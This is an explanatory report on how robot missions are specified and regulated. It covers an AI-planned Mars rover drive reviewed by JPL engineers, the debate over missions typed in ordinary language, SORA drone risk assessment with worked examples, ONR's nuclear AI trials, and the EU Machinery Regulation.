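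The rover's drivers changed the route before the drive, although NASA describes it as made without input from human route planners. Photographs from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed sand ripples more clearly on both sides of a narrow corridor, and the drivers split that part of the route into shorter segments. Anthropic calls the changes minor, but sand can end a mission. The Spirit rover got stuck in it in 2009 and never got free. The engineers estimated that this way of working would halve route-planning time.

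The demonstration is good evidence that a general model can draft a route that experts accept with few changes, but weaker evidence about missions typed by an ordinary operator. The model had one narrow task, and it produced a kind of plan that JPL already knew how to simulate and review. The rover's navigation system, AutoNav, can also steer around obstacles between waypoints, so the plan did not have to account for every rock. The two drives totaled 456 m, about 1% of the distance Perseverance had covered by October 2026.

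On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over AI safeguards, according to O'Brien and Toropin's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety dispute* (2026). NASA was among the agencies that told FedScoop they had stopped or planned to stop. In August a federal judge found the government's actions illegal and barred it from enforcing the rules against the company, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The dispute did not concern the quality of the rover's routes. In October, when Perseverance broke the record for distance driven on another world, NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reported that rover planners on Earth selected its waypoints. AutoNav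 had evaluated the terrain for more than 90% of the 45 km.

### Too open to assure, or easier to specify

Some safety engineers would object in principle to missions typed in ordinary language, because a safety case covers a specific application in a specific environment, and a robot that accepts any request has no specific application. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risks of general-purpose models without defined operating conditions, and this applies even more strongly when the model controls a machine. The evidence so far supports this caution. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI-controlled robots, found no evidence of sustained, unattended operation across a broad and validated range of conditions.

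The opposing view is based on how badly people write specifications. The two experts in Menghi and colleagues' study often interpreted the same English requirement differently, and the dressing robot's requirements took weeks to formalise. Success conditions written for robot tests have similar faults. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of one system's failed attempts, about a quarter of which involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it. A model could draft a complete mission definition in minutes, flag a missing time limit, and prompt the operator to specify whether "hot" refers to radiation or temperature.

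Quartey favours this approach. His system, LIMP, turns an instruction into explicit constraints and a map of the objects mentioned, so that a person can inspect the robot's interpretation before it acts. Sample runs like those in the farm planner may be even easier to check, because people can read them without knowing formal logic. If the waste-store operator saw "measure at point 1, air temperature too high, return to the entrance", they would probably notice the mistake at once, but an arbiter model that had also taken "hot" to mean temperature would miss it.

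This works only if the operator reads what the system shows and the samples include the case that matters. The farmer with the 285-foot field would probably have approved a run that planted 300 feet, since he had estimated the length himself. Asking too often could also make operators approve everything without reading it. Questions are therefore most useful when the difference between two interpretations would affect safety.

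The two positions are easier to reconcile if the model may combine only tasks that engineers have already assured, inside a fixed operating envelope and under fixed rules. The safety case then covers a defined family of missions. An operator could ask the waste-store robot to measure point 2 again, because driving, measuring and returning are all assured tasks. To look underneath a drum for a leak, the robot would have to approach closer than 1 m, so the system should refuse that request and refer it to the engineers.

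The rules for such a family also have to cover effects that build up over many missions, such as the camera's radiation dose. If operators keep requesting readings, the software would have to track the total dose and reject any mission that could push the total over the camera's limit.

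## Permission to operate: drones, nuclear sites and mobile machinery

A robot's mission may need a regulator's permission, whether an engineer or an AI model defines it. Permission usually depends on a description of the mission, but laws differ on who must write it. For higher-risk drone flights in the EU, the operator describes the flight and an aviation authority approves it. On a UK nuclear site, the dutyholder must make its own case that the work is safe. For mobile machines sold in the EU, the manufacturer defines the intended work and working area before the machine reaches its user.

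### How SORA classifies a drone flight

EU law puts drone flights into three categories. Flights in the "open" category need no individual permission, and flights in the "certified" category face rules similar to those for crewed aircraft. For the "specific" category in between, operators can use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which comes from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The current version, 2.5, appeared in JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, adapted it in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). The UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* contains the UK version, also based on 2.5.

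The aim is to cause less than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who have nothing to do with the flight. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the limit is one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mainly look out for each other, and one per billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. SORA has ten steps:

1. Describe the operation, including the place, height, speed, drone and weather limits, and what the crew will do if something goes wrong.
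2. Find the ground risk class, from 1 to 10, which depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people live below.
3. Lower this class, if possible, with mitigations such as a parachute.
4. Find the air risk class, from a (lowest) to d, which depends on the type of airspace.
5. Lower this class, if possible, by restricting where or when the drone flies.
6. Decide how the pilot or the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft.
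7. Look up the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI, which represents how confident everyone must be that the flight will stay under control.
8. Work out how reliably the drone must stay inside its area, given the people around it.
9. Look up how strictly each of 17 safety objectives applies. They cover matters such as maintenance, crew training and the drone's design.
10. Put the evidence together and submit it to the authority.

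EASA advises operators to discuss the result of the first nine steps with the authority before completing the tenth. If the authority disagrees about the class, the operator can change the flight before collecting evidence for the wrong level.

Step 1 divides the space around the flight into zones. The **flight geography** is where the drone flies in normal operation. If the drone leaves the flight geography, it enters the surrounding **contingency volume** and has to return or land safely. The **ground risk buffer** is a strip of ground around both, where an out-of-control drone should come down. The UK CAA's *Operational volume, ground risk buffer and adjacent area* asks applicants to give the coordinates of these volumes and explain how they calculated the sizes.

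### An inspection flight over farmland

Suppose a company wants to inspect a line of pylons with a multirotor drone that is 1.5 m across and has a top speed of 20 m/s. It will fly along a corridor at up to 10 m/s and 50 m high, and the pilot will keep it in sight. The airspace is in class b, where meeting a crewed aircraft is unlikely but possible.

With EASA's standard assumptions, the contingency volume extends sideways by the sum of:

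- 3 m for errors in satellite positioning, 3 m for errors in holding position and 1 m for errors in the map
- 10 m that the drone covers while the pilot takes one second to react
- 5.1 m to stop, from v²/(2g × tan 45°), where 45° is the drone's maximum tilt

This comes to 22.1 m. A similar calculation adds 13.1 m above the corridor, so the top of the contingency volume is at 63.1 m. Under the simplest rule, the width of the ground risk buffer is this height plus half the drone's width, which gives 63.9 m. Adding the 22.1 m, the company has to count the people within 86 m of the corridor.

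These calculations are worth checking. EASA's sample application lists a sideways contingency volume of 34.5 m, but the formula gives 19.6 m for the sample's inputs.

For a drone of up to 3 m and 35 m/s in air risk class b, and without mitigations, the tables give:

| People per km² in the busiest part of the area | Ground risk class | SAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled area with no uninvolved people | 1 | II |
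| Under 5 | 3 | II |
| Under 50 | 4 | III |
| Under 500 | 5 | IV |
| Under 5,000 | 6 | V |
| Under 50,000 | 7 | VI |
| Over 50,000 | 8 | None: the flight belongs in the certified category |

The population map shows nobody living within 86 m of the corridor, so the flight is in ground risk class 3 and needs SAIL II. Step 8 also covers the surrounding 5 km. If that area averages fewer than 500 people per km² and no crowd of 40,000 or more gathers within 1 km, the lowest containment level is enough.

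### The same flight, 50 m higher

The company now wants to fly at up to 100 m. The buffer grows to 113.9 m, and the company has to count people within 136 m of the corridor. One map square, which begins 110 m away, contains a house with five people.

*SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, by the engineering consultancy Egis, shows the effect of such a house. The map's squares are 200 m wide, so five people in one square amount to 125 people per km², which moves the flight up two ground risk classes.

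| | Up to 50 m | Up to 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the corridor to the edge of the buffer | 86 m | 136 m |
| Highest population density | 0 per km² | 125 per km² |
| Ground risk class | 3 | 5 |
| SAIL | II | IV |
| Safety objectives with no proof required | 6 | 0 |
| Objectives at low level (the operator declares that it meets them) | 10 | 0 |
| Objectives at medium level (the operator normally supplies evidence) | 1 | 13 |
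| Objectives at high level (the authority or its appointed body verifies them) | 0 | 4 |
| Proof that the drone's design is suitable | Designer's statement | Verification report from EASA |

The company could try to avoid this in several ways. If the drone could not break through the roof of the house, the company might subtract one class for shelter, which would bring the flight down to SAIL III. Egis points out that SORA's verbal description of a "lightly populated" area, with fewer than 50 people per km², also fits a place like this. Using that description would also give SAIL III, but EASA intends the descriptions for places without an accurate map. EASA also allows a different formula for a multi-rotor drone's buffer, based on how far the drone would travel while falling, with no allowance for wind. This gives 48.8 m, so the house would be outside the area and the flight would stay at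 SAIL II.

The same flight can therefore need SAIL II, III or IV, depending on which calculation the authority accepts. The tables make these differences easy to see, but they don't replace judgement.

The classes also don't depend on how the drone makes decisions, so a flight has the same class whether a pilot steers or software chooses the route. Autonomy matters only later, when the operator has to meet the safety objectives. For example, EASA has extra guidance for SAIL II drones with novel or complex features and little operating experience. SORA covers only deaths among uninvolved people, so an operator wanting to fly over a nuclear site would have to assess possible damage to the site separately.

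The authorisation covers flights within its stated limits. The company couldn't fly at 100 m with permission for 50 m, but it might be able to inspect another line of pylons. EASA lets authorities consider a general authorisation for operators who can show that they size the zones correctly at each new location.

### UK nuclear sites

UK law mostly sets goals for nuclear sites, stating what the dutyholder must achieve but not how, so no table sets the level of proof an inspection robot needs. The main goal is to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the dutyholder must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. For the waste-store robot, the dutyholder would define the mission and its limits, compare the robot with alternatives such as remote control, and make the safety case. ONR would then judge whether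 the argument was good enough.

The April 2026 report on ONR's trials with nuclear companies describes how this could work for AI. Participants built mock safety cases around three claims: that the requirements for the system are sufficiently defined, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will continue to meet them. ONR found that if requirements are incomplete, the risk assessment has no clear reference point and failures become hard to identify.

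One of the trial systems sorts X-ray images of welds by whether they show unacceptable defects. A false alarm creates extra work, while a missed defect could eventually let radioactive material leak, so the requirements have to specify how to balance the two. The target is to detect 90% of the defects that matter, with 95% confidence. The system could meet this target by finding all 29 defects in a test, by the same reasoning as for a run of successful missions (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). Even 29 defects may be hard to collect, because good manufacturing leaves few to learn from, as ONR notes.

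A definition can also limit how much depends on the AI. In another trial case, software identifies certain items of nuclear waste in camera images. It currently detects about 80% of them, while the people who do the job now have sent no waste to the wrong place. The design therefore includes a separate gamma detector, which doesn't use AI, to check how radioactive the chosen items are. ONR also wants people and AI to have clearly defined roles and decision limits, and wants operators to understand what the system is for and how it can fail.

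A dutyholder that moves an AI system to a new use has to reassess the safety case, even if the function is similar. Some lessons may carry over, but fewer if the new use relies more on the AI. Smaller changes don't always require complete revalidation, but ONR recommends assessing how each one affects the inputs, the system's behaviour and any safety functions that depend on the system. Changes outside the software can matter too. For example, new lamps in the waste store could make the camera images differ from those used to train the robot's software.

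The report is not a formal regulatory position, and an independent team at ONR would decide on any real system. The trials revealed no fundamental reason why the proposed systems would be incompatible with existing regulation, but whether they could meet the safety requirements would depend on their detailed design. ONR made a stronger claim when it announced the report, saying that the project "demonstrated that a wider range of AI uses can be pursued safely", but discussions of mock safety cases can't demonstrate that.

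The report summarises ONR-commissioned research, dated April 2026, which found no suitable way yet to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. The research also concluded that sites could still use AI successfully in many applications by combining it with other technology, as with the gamma detector. The trials covered only image analysis, so the findings apply to the waste-store robot only by analogy.

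### Mobile machinery in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, manufacturers follow the older Machinery Directive. Some sources still give the original date of 14 January, but a table from the consultancy IBF Solutions shows that it was corrected. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the date did not change when the EU amended its AI law in July 2026. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the amendment resolves an overlap that could have placed two sets of duties on AI safety components in machinery. The Regulation will also apply in Northern Ireland, according to a paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly.

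The Regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery with a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions, within its travel and working area, without an operator's constant involvement. The manufacturer must assess the risks of the intended use and of readily predictable misuse. The instructions must describe the intended travel areas, working areas and danger zones. The machine must either work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, or detect people, domestic animals and obstacles nearby. If the risk assessment shows that one of these isn't enough, the machine needs both.

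A further rule covers machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, such as behaviour that changes through learning. Their control systems must not make them act beyond their "defined task and movement space", so for these machines the white paper's recommendation to define tasks clearly is close to a legal duty. This rule may not apply to a robot that runs a fixed, hand-written program, but the others still do.

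Where relevant, the machine must have a supervisory function that sends information and warnings to a person elsewhere. This person may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. They may do so only while they can see the working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

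This could cause trouble for the waste-store robot, because the walls sometimes cut its radio link. If a lost link counts as an inactive supervisory function, the robot would have to stop and keep absorbing radiation. The Regulation leaves some room for interpretation, because it requires the function only "where relevant" and defines the surveillance as non-permanent. It also excludes machinery for nuclear installations, but only if complying might undermine nuclear safety. Installing extra antennas inside the store might be easier than relying on either argument.

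The rules on stopping depend on the operating envelope. The machine must slow down, stop and stay still safely under every load, speed, floor condition and slope that the manufacturer allows, so a manufacturer that permits damp concrete must provide brakes that work on it. Once the machine receives a stop command, nothing may prevent it from stopping. It must also perform its safety functions by itself, even while a supervisor is giving orders.

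The manufacturer carries out the assessment for most machines, but certain categories have special procedures that can involve an independent body. A later physical or digital change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

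A sampling arm that doubled the waste-store robot's mass could meet this definition if the robot then needed a counterweight to stop it tipping. HMS Networks, which sells industrial communications equipment, warns in a 2023 white paper that a user who integrates a machine into a larger system may become the manufacturer of that system, with all the manufacturer's duties. The paper treats any new or increased hazard as enough, a broader test than the European Union's definition of a substantial modification.

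### Who decides, and what counts as a change

| | EU drones under SORA | UK nuclear sites | EU mobile machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the mission | The operator | The dutyholder | The manufacturer, as an intended use and working area |
| Who checks it | The aviation authority, with EASA checking the design from SAIL IV | The dutyholder, then ONR | The manufacturer, with an independent body for some categories |
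| What needs new approval or assessment | A flight outside the authorised limits | A new use of an AI system, or a change that weakens the safety case | An unplanned change to the machine that meets the definition above |

A change that matters greatly under one regulatory system may have no effect under another. Adding a fourth inspection point made the waste-store robot's camera absorb more radiation than its maintenance plan allowed, so the dutyholder would have to revise the safety case. The addition would not be a modification under the Machinery Regulation, because the machine itself would be the same. SORA's tables do not include the length of a flight, although the presence of a single house can greatly increase the evidence they require.

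The requirements for moving to another site also differ between the three sectors. A drone operator with a general authorisation can do its own assessment of the new site, and the user of a mobile machine needs no new approval if the area matches the instructions. A nuclear dutyholder would have to show that its evidence still applied.

### Fixed rules or goals

EASA describes SORA as a set of safety objectives without prescriptive requirements. Operators can choose how to meet many of these objectives, but the boundaries between classes work like fixed rules. For some common flights, the EU also offers standard scenarios and ready-made risk assessments, which leave operators even less to work out.

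The main advantage of fixed rules is that people know in advance what they have to do. A small drone company without safety engineers can look up its class, and a competitor planning the same flight should get the same answer. Fixed rules are also harder to argue with. A drone operator can't avoid the population table by promising that its pilot will pay attention, whereas Tesla could argue that limits on where Autopilot works did not apply to a system with an attentive driver.

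But rules depend on what the people who wrote them expected. EASA's safety objectives come from a list that experts have used in the past, and the tables treat a drone that chooses its own route the same as one that doesn't. A fixed rule can even be dangerous in an unusual place. For example, a rule to stop when supervision fails could be dangerous in the waste store.

A goal-setting system lets the site choose the safest response there. ONR also argues that such a system handles new technology better than a rules-based one, because laws and standards take time to catch up. This is plausible, but ONR is judging its own system, and the trials did not test the same AI under a rules-based one.

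Goals also require more skill from everyone. ONR says the expertise needed to judge AI suppliers' products is currently limited in the nuclear sector. Its trials took seven months, involved more than 20 people from ten organisations, and resulted in no approvals. That much effort may be reasonable for nuclear sites, because few are alike and a failure could be very serious, but not for every drone flight along a line of pylons.

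Goal-setting regulators also rely on something like rules in practice. ONR often judges whether a dutyholder has done enough by comparing the work with established good practice. ONR says that good practice for AI on nuclear sites is still emerging and that extensive use has yet to validate it. The first dutyholder to propose a robot like the one in the waste store would therefore have to justify many choices that later applicants may be able to copy.
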